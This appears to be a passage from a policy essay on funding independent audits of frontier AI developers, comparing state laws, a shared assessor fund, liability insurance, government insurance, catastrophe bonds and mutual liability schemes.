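Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that companies can satisfy Illinois's AI law by following federal rules only if those rules also require independent audits. California and New York set no such condition. Congress could still override all three states' laws.

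The White House accord is weaker than any of these laws because it lets the companies decide who chooses the outside reviewer, who pays for the review and who reads it. A company that ignored a bad finding would face criticism but no legal penalty under the accord.

### A common fund

None of these rules stops a company from paying its auditor directly. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) proposed that the leading companies pay into a fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimated at roughly $10 million to $50 million.

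Assessors would also rotate after a set period and have a protected way to report interference. But with few qualified assessors, the same people might return after a short gap.

The proposal's main weakness is that the companies could stop contributing. Koivula and Tlaie suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, provide the initial funding. If the fund's assessors then criticised several members, the members could cut their contributions together without singling out any assessor. A compulsory levy would prevent this. Illinois law already charges large developers a share of the state's costs for running the scheme. The legislature could have collected the auditors' fees in the same way and let the state assign the auditors.

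### Insurance against licensing

Under compulsory liability insurance, an AI company would have to buy a policy that pays the people the company harms. The insurer would assess the company before setting a premium, and would lose money if it underestimated the risk. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this is better than licensing because a licensed verifier earns its fee whether or not its certificate is right.

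The idea has worked for older machines. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners formed an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the bodies that now inspect German cars. An insurer of boilers soon learns whether its inspectors are any good, because it sees whether the boilers they pass explode.

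An insurer of AI catastrophes might never learn that it has underestimated the risk. Suppose the law requires $1 billion of cover and the true chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 per year. The insurer would pay out $1 million a year on average. If it believes the chance is 1 in 10,000, it might charge $300,000 a year and expect a comfortable profit. It would have a 99% chance of going ten years without a claim and collecting $3 million. Its managers could earn bonuses throughout, and more careful insurers would lose customers to it. The rarity of catastrophes weakens licensing too, because a licensed verifier could be wrong for just as long.

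The policy's limit causes another problem. Suppose a safety measure halves the yearly chance of an accident that would cost $100 billion, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The measure saves society an average of $50 million a year but saves the insurer only $500,000, because the insurer never pays more than $1 billion. The insurer therefore has no reason to offer a discount large enough to pay for a $10 million measure, even though the measure is well worth having. A licensing agency could require it.

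The insurer has better incentives when harms are smaller and more frequent, because it pays for most or all of the damage and gets enough claims to correct its prices. It may care more about safety than its customers do. The Institute for Law and AI gives the example of a fire insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood and so gains when one fireproof house protects the houses around it.

AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes insurers' reluctance to cover AI mainly to a lack of information, since they can't see which models their customers use or whether the safeguards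 exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still never developed a good way to verify their customers' security.

Audits could supply that information, so insurance and licensing can work together. An insurer could choose and pay a licensed auditor before offering cover. The auditor would then work for a firm that loses money when a reassuring report is wrong, at least up to the policy's limit. The state would still have to check that the insurer had enough capital to pay claims.

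Trout (2024) proposed that a government agency insure against AI disasters. Developers would pay a risk-based fee for each training run above a certain size, and independent experts would help to model the risk. A government can pay larger claims than a private insurer, but taxpayers would bear the loss if the fee were too low. Officials who underestimated the risk would lose nothing themselves, and AI companies would have a reason to lobby for a lower fee.

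Catastrophe bonds would move the loss to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes how investors would put money in a separate fund and receive a regular return from the AI company, but lose the money if a defined catastrophe occurred. The fund guarantees that the money is available, and the return investors demand gives outsiders an estimate of the risk from people who don't gain from a reassuring one. But a risk of 1 in 1,000 would justify a return only 0.09 percentage points higher than a risk of 1 in 10,000, and ordinary movements in the bond market could easily hide that difference.

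Companies might watch each other more closely if they shared the cost of accidents. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discusses making AI companies partly liable for one another's catastrophes, which could lead them to form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. Similarly, if damage from an accident at an American nuclear plant exceeds that plant's own insurance, the owners of all the others must contribute. After Three Mile Island, the plants' operators also founded an institute that inspects every plant. Its inspectors can be blunt with a plant's managers, but it keeps their ratings confidential, even from people who live nearby.
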